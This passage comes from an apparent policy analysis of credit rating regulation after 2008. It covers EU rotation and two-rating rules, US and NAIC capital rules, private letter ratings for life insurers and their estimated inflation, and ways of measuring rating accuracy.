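Rotation reduces the future income that an agency can lose by being strict. Suppose an originator's deals bring an agency five fees a year of €0.5 million each. If the agency expects to keep the business for ten years, it risks €25 million by refusing the first AAA rating. With a four-year limit, it risks €10 million on the first deal and only €0.5 million on the last. The effect is weaker if the agency hopes to return after the break, or if the client also buys other kinds of ratings from it.

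The Commission's first proposal, in 2011, would have applied rotation to far more ratings. In the final regulation, lawmakers justified the narrower scope partly by cost, since rating a new client costs more than monitoring an old one. Frequent changes could also make ratings less consistent. Lawmakers thought re-securitisations were a safer place to start because each deal is largely unique, so little knowledge is lost when a new agency takes over. A company's rating depends more on that company's ability to pay, which an agency learns about over many years.

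This choice left the rule with almost nothing to regulate, because the European market for re-securitisations never recovered from the crisis. ESMA found that no agency had rated a new re-securitisation in the EU since the rule took effect in June 2013. The European Commission's *Report on alternative tools to external credit ratings* confirmed in October 2016 that nobody had yet applied the rule.

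Even if the market had revived, there were too few agencies for rotation to work well. Only S&P, Moody's, Fitch and DBRS had ever rated re-securitisations in the EU, and each security needed two ratings. An issuer that began with two of the four would have had only the other two to switch to, and an issuer that began with three would have had only one. An issuer could have avoided rotation by using all four, because the rotation rule does not apply when at least four agencies each rate more than 10% of an originator's outstanding re-securitisations.

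ESMA received 62 responses when it consulted issuers, investors and agencies. Fifteen opposed the existing rotation rule and none supported it. Thirty opposed extending the rule to other securities and three were in favour. Issuers and agencies had an interest in keeping their relationships with each other, but no investor who gave a clear opinion supported rotation either.

Respondents feared that ratings would change with each new agency's method, even if the borrower's finances had not changed. This is a serious objection to rotation for companies, but it matters less for re-securitisations because the old agency can continue to monitor the deals it rated.

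### Two ratings for structured securities

Article 8c requires an issuer seeking a rating for a structured security to hire at least two agencies. The agencies must work independently and have no ownership or board links with each other. Lawmakers wanted investors to have competing assessments and to rely less on any one agency.

How much a second rating reduces rating shopping depends partly on how investors use it. In the earlier example of three honest agencies, the highest rating was 0.85 notches too high on average. An issuer that must publish two ratings will choose the highest two, and the lower of these is the middle of the three, which is correct on average. Investors who rely on the lower rating therefore avoid the bias, while those who average the two still overrate the security by 0.42 notches.

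The EU wanted both second ratings and more competition, but in this simple model a second rating gives less protection as more agencies enter the market. With six agencies to choose from, the number that rated structured securities in the EU in 2015, the lower of the best two ratings is on average 0.64 notches too high.

A second rating gives less protection against catering, because both agencies may loosen their standards to please the same client. Griffin and colleagues found that most AAA CDO tranches already had ratings from both S&P and Moody's before the crisis. A two-rating rule would therefore have changed little in that market.

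In Europe, too, the rule mostly formalised existing practice. Many respondents told ESMA that issuers already bought two ratings, and one said the European Central Bank (ECB) required two before it would lend against a structured security. Only one issuer said the rule had made it buy an additional rating, at an estimated cost of €70,000.

The European Commission was more positive, noting that more agencies, including small ones, had begun to rate structured securities. But it pointed out that the rule can affect the market only if investors know about the second rating.

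Another provision addresses ratings shopping more directly by requiring agencies to disclose every issuer or security submitted to them for an initial review or preliminary rating, whether or not the issuer then hires them. Investors can therefore learn that a third agency looked at a deal but did not rate it. The provision does not expressly require the agency to reveal what rating it would have given.

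It is hard to tell how consistently issuers follow the two-rating rule, which national regulators enforce. Figures in ESMA's *CRA Market Share Report* (2025) imply an average of about 1.4 ratings per structured security. This average does not prove that issuers are breaking the rule, because the data include securities from issuers outside the EU and omit ratings that agencies issued abroad and endorsed for European use.

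### Small agencies and market shares

Under Article 8d, an issuer that plans to hire two or more agencies must consider at least one with no more than 10% of the EU market. If it doesn't hire an agency that small, it must document the decision. National regulators enforce this rule as well. ESMA found in 2015 that they had not fully enforced it and that few issuers knew about it. In April 2016 ESMA published a voluntary standard form for recording the decision.

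Issuers have good commercial reasons to hire a large agency and document that choice. Some investors told ESMA they considered only ratings from the three largest agencies. In 2016 the ECB recognised only those three and DBRS when it assessed collateral, so a rating from any other agency was less useful to an issuer. Documenting the choice costs almost nothing, but one issuer said studying a new agency's methods could be expensive.

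The three largest agencies' combined share of EU revenue was almost exactly the same in 2024 as in 2014:

| Agency | Share in 2014 | Share in 2024 |
|---|---:|---:|
| S&P | 40.4% | 50.4% |
| Moody's | 34.7% | 29.6% |
| Fitch | 16.8% | 11.8% |
| The three together | 91.9% | 91.9% |
| All others | 8.1% | 8.1% |

The market became more concentrated by one common measure, the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which is the sum of the squares of all firms' percentage shares. A monopoly scores 10,000. The index rose from about 3,120 to 3,570 because S&P gained ten percentage points of market share while Moody's and Fitch lost share.

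These figures are an imperfect test of the 2013 rules. The earlier ones include the United Kingdom, which has since left the EU, and both sets count income from services other than ratings. The largest agencies might also have grown more without the rules. But the figures show no sign of the shift toward small agencies that lawmakers wanted. The United Kingdom kept Article 8d, and its financial regulator, the FCA, also found a highly concentrated market there in its *Credit Rating Agency UK market share report for 2024*.

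Some small agencies have done better than the totals suggest. Scope, a German agency, raised its share of revenue from 0.14% to 1.23%. It rates 33% of the non-financial corporate securities in ESMA's data, more than Fitch, but that count includes unsolicited ratings, which issuers don't pay for. DBRS rates nearly a fifth of the structured securities. Because DBRS earns only 2% of total revenue, an issuer can satisfy Article 8d by considering it, even for structured securities, where it is already well established.

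Regulation burdens small agencies, although they can obtain exemptions from some rules. One told ESMA that compliance had cost it about €500,000 a year, and another put the cost at 10% to 12% of its revenue.

### Shareholders and fees

Article 6a forbids anyone who owns 5% or more of one rating agency to own 5% or more of another. The main exception is for holdings through diversified funds that the investor does not control. Related rules include a ban on issuing a new rating for a company that owns 10% or more of the agency, or whose board includes a 10% shareholder of the agency. If the agency has already rated such a company, it must disclose the conflict and consider whether to revise or withdraw the rating.

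These limits address a different problem from the client pressure that affected mortgage ratings. The fee rules in Annex I come closer to addressing that pressure. Fees must reflect actual costs, must not discriminate between clients and must not depend on the rating. In principle, a large arranger can no longer bargain for a lower price unless its deals cost less to rate. But an issuer can get a preliminary rating and then hire another agency, so an agency's income still depends on whether the issuer likes the result.

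The fee rule was also hard to enforce. In 2015 ESMA asked lawmakers to make breaches of the rule an infringement, because it could not otherwise fine an agency for overcharging. ESMA reported frequent fee increases at the largest agencies and took them as a sign of weak competition. Some insurers complained to the European Commission that agencies were charging up to 80% more for the use of ratings in reports to regulators.

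### Liability under Article 35a

Article 35a lets an investor or an issuer sue a rating agency for damages even without a contract between them. The claimant must show that the agency broke one of the rules listed in the regulation, intentionally or with gross negligence, and that the breach affected the rating and caused a loss. Proving this is easier than proving that an agency did not believe its rating, which American fraud claims often require.

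But a bad rating is not enough for a claim under Article 35a. If a security rated AAA later defaults, the investor probably has no claim if the agency's analysts carefully followed a lenient method, but may have one if the agency knowingly let an analyst with a forbidden conflict of interest work on the rating and this raised the grade. The European Union justified the high standard of fault by noting that different methods can produce different ratings, none of them incorrect.

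An investor must also have relied on the rating reasonably. Another article forbids banks, insurers and funds to rely solely or mechanically on ratings, so a fund that bought a security only because it was rated AAA may have no claim. A fund that did its own analysis may struggle to show that the rating caused its loss. According to the regulation's preamble, the duty to do such analysis should not prevent courts from finding an agency liable.

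National law defines terms such as gross negligence, so the outcome of a lawsuit may depend on which country's law applies. Issuers can sue too, for instance over a downgrade that raised their borrowing costs. Liability may therefore make an agency hesitate to downgrade an issuer as well as to give a generous rating.

### Fines and the 2016 review

Fines under the EU rules are low for large rating agencies. The 2013 regulation set fines of €500,000 to €750,000 for the most heavily penalised group of infringements. The European Commission concluded in 2016 that the possible fines did not deter agencies, and contrasted them with the $77 million that S&P had agreed to pay American authorities the year before. ESMA wanted fines that better reflected an agency's turnover. It took action against DBRS in June 2015 because the agency's compliance department lacked a formal work plan and kept inadequate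 records.

The 2013 regulation also required the Commission to examine other ways of paying for ratings. ESMA advised it to let agencies keep choosing whether to charge issuers, investors or both. The Commission agreed because every payment model could create conflicts of interest and it saw no essential need to favour one. This is a weak argument for leaving the system alone, because some conflicts may be much worse than others. The Commission also objected that letting governments assign agencies to issuers could divide the market along national lines and create conflicts over ratings of government debt.

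The Commission described an option in which each agency would pay a fixed percentage of its revenue into a common fund, and the best performer would receive the money. This would reward accuracy without changing who chose the agency, but the Commission doubted how well the incentive would work.

The regulation had asked for a report on two public alternatives, a European agency to rate governments and a foundation to rate everything else. The Commission rejected both because it expected them to cost more than they were worth. It argued that investors already had plenty of information about governments from the EU's own economic reports, the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank. That argument is reasonable for government ratings but does not apply to structured securities, which had much less good public information. The Commission gave few separate reasons for rejecting the foundation.

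It expected the market to remain a highly concentrated oligopoly for the foreseeable future. It also warned that forcing issuers to use agencies that investors did not value could have unintended consequences and attract few new competitors.

ESMA issued another call for evidence in 2026. Scope Ratings (2026) supported its response with eight documents about private credit (loans from funds and insurers instead of banks) and how it is rated. Scope competes with the agencies that issue these ratings, so it has an interest in the debate. But private ratings do pose a difficulty for the European approach, because a second opinion or a public database of ratings is of little use to outsiders who cannot see the private rating.

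## Ratings in capital rules for banks and insurers

Many financial regulators use ratings to decide how much capital a firm must hold. Capital is the money a firm's owners have at stake, and it absorbs losses before depositors, policyholders or lenders lose anything. Owners expect a higher return than lenders do, so capital is expensive. After the crisis, Congress ordered federal regulators to remove ratings from their rules. State insurance regulators replaced ratings only for mortgage securities, so a high rating still reduces the capital an insurer must hold for most of the bonds it buys.

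### The value of a notch to a life insurer

State regulators convert the rating of each bond a life insurer owns into a capital charge, which is a percentage of the bond's value in the insurer's accounts. Drexler and Polacek (2026), in *Market Knows Best*, a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, explain that regulators used six broad categories until 2021 and now use 20. Some of the charges are:

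| Rating | Charge before 2021 | Charge now | Capital now needed for a $100 million bond |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| A- | 0.39% | 1.016% | $1.0 million |
| BBB- | 1.26% | 2.168% | $2.2 million |
| BB+ | 4.46% | 3.151% | $3.2 million |
| BB | 4.46% | 4.537% | $4.5 million |
| BB- | 4.46% | 6.017% | $6.0 million |

If an agency rates a $100 million bond BB+ when it deserves a BB-, an insurer that buys it needs about $2.9 million less capital, although the borrower is no more likely to repay. If shareholders expect that money to earn 8 percentage points more than it would in the insurer's bond portfolio, the two extra notches are worth about $229,000 a year. The actual value varies, because the full formula adjusts for diversification and most insurers hold several times the legal minimum.

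The insurer makes this gain regardless of who pays the agency. It can analyse the bond privately and show the regulator a more generous rating. Policyholders then have less protection than the rules were meant to provide, and so do other insurers, which have to contribute when a competitor fails.

The regulators introduced the 20 categories to discourage insurers from choosing the riskiest bonds in a category. AAA and A- bonds had carried the same charge, so an insurer could earn more by buying the riskier ones, and Drexler and Polacek cite earlier research showing that insurers did this. The new schedule also shrank the jump in the charge between BBB- and BB+ from 3.2 percentage points to about one. But the charge now changes at almost every notch, so an insurer needs less capital if the agency rates a bond BBB+ instead of BBB, which made no difference under the old schedule.

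### Bank rules after section 939A

Banks had a similar incentive before the crisis. Under American rules from 2001, a bank needed $1.6 million of capital to hold $100 million of a AAA mortgage tranche, $8 million if the tranche was BBB and $16 million if it was BB. Section 939A of the Dodd-Frank Act required every federal agency to find where its rules relied on credit ratings and replace those references with a standard of creditworthiness of its own choosing.

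Some regulators replaced ratings with a written standard. In 2012 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, changed its test for which bonds a bank may buy. A bond used to qualify if it was rated in the top four grades. It now qualifies if the bank concludes that the issuer has adequate capacity to pay for the life of the investment and a low risk of default. In 2013 the SEC made a similar change to its capital rule for securities firms, which had created the NRSRO category in 1975. A firm can now use the lower capital charges for a bond if it decides that the bond carries only minimal credit risk.

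This approach leaves the judgement to the bank, which benefits from leniency. A bank officer who wants the extra yield can write a memo calling the risk low, and an examiner who disagrees has to argue about the meaning of "low". A small bank without credit analysts will probably look up the rating anyway, which the regulators allow if the bank does not rely on the rating alone.

For structured securities, the bank capital rules of 2013 introduced a formula. It starts with K, the capital that a bank would need if it owned the pool's loans directly, which is usually 8% of their value, or 4% for sound first mortgages. It then allows for W, the share of loans that are at least 90 days late or in similar trouble:

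adjusted requirement = (1 − W) × K + 0.5 × W

A bank must hold a dollar of capital for each dollar it owns of the layers that absorb losses up to this level. For layers above it, the requirement falls exponentially, to a minimum of 1.6%.

If a pool has K at 8% and no late loans, a tranche that absorbs losses between 10% and 15% of the pool needs $34.6 million of capital for every $100 million held. If a tenth of the loans fall seriously behind, the adjusted requirement rises from 8% to 12.2%, and the capital needed for the same tranche rises to $88.9 million. A senior tranche with a 20% cushion needs the $1.6 million minimum at first and $2.1 million after the loans deteriorate.

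An arranger cannot shop for a better result, because every bank applies the same formula to the same data. The formula also sets very high capital requirements for CDOs. If a CDO held only tranches like the 10% to 15% layer above, its own senior tranche, again with a 20% cushion, would need about $65 million of capital per $100 million. Under the 2001 rules, the same tranche needed $1.6 million if it was rated AAA. If this formula had applied in 2006, banks would have had little reason to keep such tranches.

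The formula helps much less with ordinary mortgage securities, because it treats a careful lender's loans the same as a careless one's until borrowers miss payments. The senior tranche of a new subprime pool with a 20% cushion would still have needed only $1.6 million in capital, the same amount its AAA rating required. A diligent agency could have noticed the undocumented incomes and asked for a larger cushion.

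For loans to companies, the 2013 rules kept a flat capital requirement of 8% for nearly all borrowers. Nobody can profit from an inflated rating under such a rule, but banks have an incentive to lend to riskier companies, which pay more interest and require no more capital. Insurers had the same incentive within each of their six broad categories. Regulators can reduce this incentive by measuring risk more finely, but that gives firms more reason to manipulate the inputs to the measure.

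For loans to foreign governments, the regulators used country risk classifications from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries. The OECD classifies countries from 0 to 7 so that export credit agencies can set their prices. Governments do not pay for these classifications, so the issuer-pays conflict of interest does not arise. However, the OECD does not classify its high-income members, and the American rules set the capital requirement for unclassified members at zero unless they had recently defaulted. An American bank therefore needed no capital against credit losses on German or Italian government bonds, although investors demanded a much higher yield from Italy.

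These replacements apply only to federal rules. Pension funds and other investors can still write ratings into their own guidelines, and international standards still let banks in other countries use them to set capital requirements. Section 939A does not bind state insurance regulators either. *How Insurance Regulators Ensure Insurers Have Enough Money to Pay Claims* (Sonnichsen, Oppenheim and Dunne, 2026), written on behalf of the NAIC, the state regulators' association, explains that ratings let regulators use their own analysts for checking instead of having them rate everything.

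### PIMCO, BlackRock and mortgage securities

State insurance regulators replaced ratings for one class of assets, mortgage securities, and began doing so before Congress passed Dodd-Frank. By 2009 the agencies had downgraded so many of these securities that insurers faced a large increase in required capital. The regulators' association, the NAIC, hired PIMCO, a bond fund manager, to estimate the losses on residential mortgage securities. In 2010 it hired BlackRock, another fund manager, to do the same for commercial mortgage securities.

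This changed who selected the assessor, as Franken and Wicker had wanted to do for new securities. The regulators chose one firm for each type of security, so no issuer or insurer could shop for a more favourable opinion. Both firms had conflicts of interest because they invested in bonds for clients. PIMCO also belonged to the German insurer Allianz, which owned an American life insurer subject to the same capital rules.

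At the same time, the regulators stopped basing the capital charge on a security's rating and began basing it on the difference between the security's value in the insurer's accounts and the amount the assessor expected it to repay.

Suppose PIMCO expected a security with a face value of $100 to repay $60, and the insurer had already written it down to $60. The insurer expected no further loss, so the security went into the safest category, with a capital charge of about 0.4%, or $0.24. Under a CCC rating, the charge would have been 23%, or $13.80. A lower charge makes some sense because the insurer had already absorbed a $40 loss, but capital is supposed to cover outcomes worse than expected. If a deeper slump cut the repayment to $50, the insurer would lose another $10 and have only $0.24 set aside for it.

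Becker and Opp (2013), in *Regulatory reform and risk-taking*, calculated that by 2012 insurers needed $3.73 billion of capital for their mortgage securities, compared with $19.36 billion under the old system. They concluded that the new requirements could cover expected losses but not adverse outcomes, and treated many of the bonds as riskless.

Insurers responded by keeping more risk. *Regulatory Forbearance in the U.S. Insurance Industry* (Becker, Opp and Saidi, 2022) compared how insurers handled downgraded mortgage securities with how they handled other downgraded assets, for which the rules had not changed. Insurers became much more likely to keep the mortgage securities, especially if they were short of capital. Thresholds in the new rules helped the researchers attribute this to capital requirements rather than to some other feature of the mortgage market. Insurers also crowded out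 other investors in new issues. According to a 2020 draft by Becker and colleagues, mortgage securities made up 40% of the high-yield assets in insurers' bond portfolios by 2015, mainly because insurers had kept old ones.

Keeping those securities was not necessarily a mistake, because many later repaid most of their principal, and insurers that sold in 2009 would have accepted prices depressed by the panic. The regulators may have prevented some needless sales, but they could have done so with a temporary exemption, without permanently removing the buffer for unexpected losses.

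Capital requirements fell largely because of how regulators turned loss estimates into capital, and they would have fallen even if every estimate had been perfectly accurate. The fall therefore doesn't prove that a publicly selected assessor is too lenient. The arrangement does show that a regulator can take rating selection away from issuers fairly quickly, at least for a defined set of existing securities, and that doing so does little for safety if the capital formula is weak.

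The NAIC now wants to use its own model for collateralised loan obligations (CLOs), which are securities backed by pools of company loans. Clifford Chance's *NAIC Fall 2025 National Meeting Summary* (2026) reports that the regulators had largely finished the model but postponed its use to the end of 2026. They were also considering whether it could cover other structured securities. *NAIC proposal hints at wider scrutiny of insurer investments* (St. Clair, 2026) reported in October 2026 that life insurers were opposing one part of the wider programme, a proposed change to the capital rules for asset-backed securities.

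### Private letter ratings and who pays for them

For most other bonds, insurers still depend on rating agencies, and they increasingly use private letter ratings, which outsiders cannot see. The regulators apply the same capital charge whether a bond's rating is private or public. Life insurers' holdings of privately rated bonds rose from $46 billion in 2018 to $481 billion in 2025, or from 1.5% to about 12% of their bond portfolios. These figures come from *Rating Without Market Discipline*, a 2026 working paper by Xuelin Li, Sangmin Oh and Giacomo Ricciardi of Columbia Business School. Drexler and Polacek find nearly the same total, $478 billion, or 8% of the assets in insurers' general accounts, which include more than bonds.

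Smaller agencies produced most of the growth in ratings of private securities. According to International Monetary Fund figures cited by Institutional Investor, the three largest agencies rated about 1,000 private securities in both 2019 and 2023, while the number rated by specialised firms rose from about 2,000 to 7,000.

Accounts differ on who commissions and pays for these ratings. Drexler and Polacek say that the investor pays and that only the paying party sees the result. Institutional Investor, summarizing the Columbia paper, says that the agency discloses the rating to the issuer and a limited set of investors, but does not specify who pays. KBRA, one of the main providers, states that it receives fees from "issuers, insurers, guarantors and/or underwriters of debt securities". This statement does not distinguish private ratings from public ones, and "insurers" may refer here to companies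 that guarantee bonds. An insurance company was clearly a paying client of Egan-Jones, because its requests would have pushed the agency over the SEC's 10% limit.

Who pays for private letter ratings probably varies by agency and by deal, so these ratings are not a straightforward test of either the issuer-pays or the subscriber-pays model. The payer also matters less here than in most markets, because the borrower and the insurer both gain from a high rating.

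Several large investment firms that arrange private loans also own life insurers, which can buy those loans. The *Financial Times* article "Are insurers becoming dangerously addicted to private credit ratings?" reports that privately rated assets made up 36% of the portfolio at Blackstone-owned Everlake and 24% at Apollo-owned Athene.

Insurers and fund managers say they use private ratings to keep borrowers' information confidential. Drexler and Polacek tested this explanation against the alternative that insurers wanted to reduce their capital charges. The NAIC disclosed its 20 new charges in 2017, four years before they took effect. Their effect varied widely among insurers, raising the requirement for one with many BB- bonds, for example, and lowering it for one with many BB+ bonds. If confidentiality were the only motive, both should have increased their use of private ratings by similar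 amounts.

Among insurers with more than $1 billion of assets, those facing larger increases in charges bought more privately rated bonds from 2018 onwards. The effect grew until 2021 and had disappeared by 2025. Small insurers showed no clear response, perhaps because they lacked the staff to plan so far ahead. Confidentiality may also have been a motive, but it cannot easily explain why the insurers hurt most by the new charges moved first.

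The effect may have faded because regulators began to question private ratings. Since January 2024, insurers have had to file a report explaining each private rating. Without one, regulators treat the bond as if it were rated CCC, with a capital charge of 23.8%.

### Estimates of how far private ratings are inflated

NAIC staff had compared some private ratings with their own assessments before the recent academic studies. ThinkAdvisor's *Private Asset Graders Might Be Easy Graders* (2024) reports that the private ratings were much higher and that the staff warned of insurers holding too little capital. The comparison does not show which assessments were right.

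Li, Oh and Ricciardi tracked later impairments on the bonds, which insurers record when they no longer expect to recover what a bond cost them. Privately rated bonds were twice as likely to suffer an impairment as publicly rated bonds with the same grade, yet agencies downgraded them less often. The researchers also followed bonds that moved from the regulators' own analysts to a private agency. The move raised a bond's grade more than four times as often as it lowered it. Insurers would naturally seek private ratings where they expected better grades, so this result does not measure the average bias, but it does suggest that insurers knew where to get better grades.

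The Columbia researchers estimate that insurers would need about $4.5 billion more capital, or 0.9% of the bonds' value, if capital charges on privately rated bonds reflected the bonds' impairments. The Royal Gazette notes that loss rates were below 1%, but that the years in the study were relatively calm. A recession would test the ratings better, but would also bring larger losses.

Drexler and Polacek tried to separate default risk from liquidity risk, the difficulty of selling a bond quickly at a fair price. A rating covers only default, but investors demand extra yield for both. Among bonds with the same rating and similar features, those with private ratings yielded 1.26 percentage points more than those with public ratings. That is slightly more than the yield gap between public A- and BBB- bonds, so investors treated the privately rated bonds as about three notches riskier.

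Defaults explain only part of the 1.26-percentage-point difference in yield between privately rated bonds and comparable public ones. The privately rated bonds were 0.5 percentage points more likely to default, which Drexler and Polacek equate to one notch. In their data, a one-notch fall from BBB to BBB- adds 0.57 percentage points to the yield. They attribute another 0.47 points to liquidity, assuming that insurers sell their entire holding of a bond. Together these account for about 1.04 of the 1.26 percentage points, so treating the whole difference as rating inflation would considerably exaggerate the inflation.

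The average also hides a large difference between safe and risky bonds. Among bonds rated BBB+ or better, private ratings were associated with a default rate 1.3 percentage points higher, which Drexler and Polacek equate to three rating notches. Among riskier bonds there was no significant difference. Investors seem to have recognized the extra risk, because the difference in defaults almost disappeared among bonds with the same yield. Drexler and Polacek conclude that inflated private ratings are mainly a problem for regulators, because market prices reflect the bonds' risk correctly but capital requirements do not.

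The paper's estimates rest on only 64 defaults among privately rated issues, and the full-sample result is only weakly significant. The paper also counts a bond as defaulted when it falls into the lowest NAIC category, which usually depends on a rating. If private agencies are slow to downgrade, as the Columbia study suggests, this method will miss some defaults among the bonds they rate. The liquidity cost is also partly a result of the private rating, because a buyer who cannot see or trust the rating will offer less for the bond.

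Both studies find that private ratings are too generous on average, but they seem to differ on which bonds are affected. Drexler and Polacek find the inflation among safer bonds, while KBRA points out in its reply to the Columbia paper that several of that paper's strongest results come from junk bonds. The studies measure different events, and an insurer can impair a bond long before it defaults, but that may not fully explain the difference. Until someone explains it, the evidence that private ratings are inflated is stronger than the evidence of how much they are inflated for any particular kind of bond.

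The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), an institution owned by central banks, said in an October 2025 paper on life insurance, quoted in Fi-Desk's *Ratings and Analysis*, that insurers linked to private equity firms had been more likely to move into riskier investments. This is evidence about the insurers' appetite for risk and does not show that any rating was wrong. The Financial Times reports that the BIS also considers private ratings "systematically" inflated compared with public ones, which supports the academic findings.

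### KBRA's reply

KBRA, which issues many of the ratings in question, published a response (Cox, Giacone and Halverstadt 2026) to the Columbia study in June 2026. KBRA has an obvious interest, but several of its objections are good. It argues that an impairment is an accounting decision, not a default or a change in rating. The study's main measure also counts a one-dollar impairment the same as one of several million dollars. Larger losses on public bonds could in principle offset more frequent losses on private ones.

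KBRA also objects to how the study estimated capital. The researchers converted the difference in impairments into notches, then assumed that every privately rated bond deserved a rating two notches lower. According to KBRA, the evidence is strongest for junk bonds, which make up only about 10% of privately rated holdings. The study's main data do not identify which agency issued each rating, so they cannot show whether KBRA, Egan-Jones or anyone else was too lenient. KBRA also disputes the use of employment records to suggest that the smaller agencies have less capable analysts, and notes that the large agencies had plenty of experienced staff before 2008.

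These points weaken the precise estimate more than the general finding. Drexler and Polacek used a measure closer to default and still found a difference, which was largest among the safer bonds for which KBRA considers the evidence limited. KBRA could help settle the question by publishing default rates for its private ratings alongside those for its public ones.

KBRA mainly argues that the problem is small even if the study is right. The figure it uses, about $4 billion, is 0.5% of the industry's total capital of $753 billion and would reduce the average ratio of capital to the regulatory minimum from 868% to 830%.

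This comparison understates the effect. The same figures imply a minimum of about $87 billion, so another $4 billion would raise it by 4.6%. To restore their old ratio, insurers would need about $35 billion of additional capital. The industry could still afford that, and KBRA is right that the estimate does not point to general insolvency. But the average is a poor guide to the effect on an insurer with three times the usual share of privately rated bonds.

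Powell and Morris (2026), in *Private Credit and Life-Insurer Solvency*, compared life insurers' private credit holdings with signs of financial weakness and found that insurers with more private debt were not weaker. This is useful evidence against the most alarming predictions, but less useful for judging the ratings themselves, because inflated ratings make an insurer's capital position look better than it is, and weak loans may cause no visible trouble until a recession.

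### The power to challenge a rating

In August 2024 the NAIC gave its Securities Valuation Office, the in-house team that assesses insurers' investments, the power to challenge an agency's rating. The power took effect on 1 January 2026, but Clifford Chance reported that the necessary systems were not ready, and in June KBRA still described the process as delayed. Minutes in NAIC's *Invested Assets (E) Task Force* (2026) record a report on 13 August that the process was "operational".

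Sonnichsen and colleagues describe how the office challenges a rating. If a regulator or a member of the office's staff thinks a rating is unreasonable, a committee of the office decides whether to place the bond under review. Insurers that own the bond then have 45 days to supply information and can ask for 45 more. The office analyses the bond and determines its own grade. It can proceed with the challenge only if the agency's rating differs from that grade by at least three notches.

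A group of state regulators makes the final decision after hearing from the insurer and, if the insurer wishes, the agency. If they reject the rating, the insurer can use another agency's rating. If there is none, the office's own grade determines the capital charge. The NAIC publishes an anonymised summary, and the insurer can ask for the rating to be reinstated in a later year.

The three-notch threshold protects insurers from disputes over minor differences of opinion, but it also allows considerable rating inflation. An agency could consistently rate bonds two notches too high and never face a successful challenge from the office, even though giving a BB+ to a bond that deserves a BB- cuts the insurer's capital charge nearly in half. Drexler and Polacek found average inflation of one notch across all bonds, which is well below the threshold.

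The NAIC expects to use the power rarely, for the most egregious cases. It could hardly use it often, since more than 152,000 securities relied on agencies' ratings in 2024. The threat of a challenge may still discourage the worst ratings, particularly if insurers avoid agencies whose ratings might be overturned. Insurers can also limit the damage from a challenge by obtaining a second rating in advance.

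The NAIC has proposed regular checks on rating agencies to deal with those that are too generous across many bonds. Each of the eight agencies it accepts currently supplies its own table for converting its grades into NAIC designations. In *Credit Rating Provider (E) Working Group* (2026), which contains the proposal, the NAIC acknowledges its "blind reliance" on those tables. Regulators would compare the performance of bonds that received the same designation from different agencies' ratings, then examine a sample of ratings where the results looked inconsistent. Existing agencies would keep a provisional status for 36 months while regulators reviewed them. In serious cases, the NAIC could stop accepting an agency's ratings.

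The proposal drew about 90 pages of comments. Hilton (2026) reports in *Insurers, rating firms push back on NAIC credit rating oversight plan* that life insurers supported the idea but wanted to know what would trigger penalties. Another critic called the plan "unchecked discretion" because it left terms such as "reasonable" and "material" undefined. The working group's chair replied that the NAIC would not tell agencies which methods to use. In August 2026 the regulators asked their staff and the consulting firm PwC to prepare a revised draft.

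S&P and KBRA both warned against treating disagreement as a sign of poor work, and S&P said that pressure to agree could produce herd behaviour. Both have a commercial interest in lighter supervision, but herding is a real danger. A strict agency would stand out as much as a lenient one, and before 2008 S&P and Moody's moved toward each other's more generous CDO ratings without any regulator asking them to. Fitch suggested judging agencies on their record of defaults and rating changes instead. That would be fairer to a strict agency, but many kinds of private credit are too new to have much of a record, and regulators have to set capital requirements for them now.

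## Whether public ratings became more accurate

Researchers disagree about whether published ratings became more accurate after the 2008 crisis, partly because accuracy can mean several things. When an agency changes its standards, its ratings can improve on one measure and get worse on another.

### Measures of accuracy

According to *The Financial Crisis and Corporate Credit Ratings* (deHaan 2016), the agencies' highest priority is to rank borrowers correctly at a given date, so that those with lower ratings default more often. Investors and regulators also need each grade to have a fairly steady default rate, because they use grades to set limits and capital charges. An agency that rated every borrower two notches too high could still rank them correctly, but it would not meet this second need.

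Two further measures concern the boundary between investment grade and junk. A missed default is an investment-grade rating on a bond that defaults within a year, and a false warning is a junk rating on a bond that does not. Suppose an agency rates 1,000 firms, 20 of which default within a year. One default comes from the 600 safest firms, four from the 150 in the middle and 15 from the 250 weakest. The agency can put the middle group on either side of the boundary:

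| | Middle group rated investment grade | Middle group rated junk |
|---|---:|---:|
| Investment-grade firms | 750 | 600 |
| Junk firms | 250 | 400 |
| Missed defaults | 5 of 20 (25%) | 1 of 20 (5%) |
| False warnings | 235 of 980 (24%) | 381 of 980 (39%) |

The stricter boundary prevents four missed defaults and adds 146 false warnings. It does not change the ranking, since the middle group still ranks between the other two. The default rate falls on both sides of the boundary, from 0.7% to 0.2% for investment grade and from 6% to just under 5% for junk, although no firm has become safer. Anyone who looked only at default rates by grade could mistake the lower rates for better analysis.

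Many of the ratings counted as false warnings are reasonable. A firm with a 5% chance of defaulting within a year deserves a junk rating, but that rating will count as a false warning 19 times out of 20. Because defaults are rare, the false-warning rate is close to the share of bonds rated junk, so it mainly measures how strict the agency is.

Bond prices provide a quicker test. If a bond's price drops when an agency downgrades it, the downgrade presumably gave investors new information, though the price may also drop because the downgrade forces some funds to sell. If the price barely moves, investors may have already known the bad news or no longer trust the agency.

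### Corporate bonds

Dimitrov, Palia and Tang, in *Impact of the Dodd-Frank Act on Credit Ratings*, suspected that the Act's tougher liability rules might make ratings worse. Investors may sue over an investment-grade rating on a company that defaults, but hardly anyone will sue over a junk rating on a company that survives. An agency could therefore protect itself by lowering ratings regardless of what its analysts believed, and investors would then learn less from its downgrades.

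"Impact of the Dodd-Frank Act on Credit Ratings" compared 18,606 rating announcements on American corporate bonds from January 2006 to July 2010, when the Act passed, with 8,019 from the next 22 months. After adjustment for companies' finances, the odds of a junk rating were 1.19 times as high after the Act, and the odds of a false warning were 1.84 times as high. The average fall in bond prices around a downgrade shrank from 1.02% to 0.65%, while the response to upgrades did not change. The effects were strongest in industries where Fitch had a small market share. This fits the idea that S&P and Moody's were guarding their reputations, because they had more profit to protect in those industries.

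The unadjusted figures moved in the opposite direction, with the average rating improving from about BB+ to BBB- and false warnings falling from 44.8% to 39.2%. Dimitrov and colleagues attribute this to the economic recovery, which strengthened companies' profits and balance sheets. Under the old standard, those companies' ratings should have improved even more.

No bond in the sample defaulted within a year of receiving an investment-grade rating, so stricter ratings could add false warnings but could not reduce missed defaults. The test therefore could not detect the main benefit of greater caution.

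To get a fuller picture, deHaan used every outstanding rating once a year, including those that had not changed, on the reasoning that an agency that leaves a rating alone has in effect repeated it. He divided the years 2004 to 2013 into three periods, with the crisis running from July 2007 to June 2009:

| Measure | Before the crisis | During | After |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Ranking score | 0.782 | 0.930 | 0.923 |
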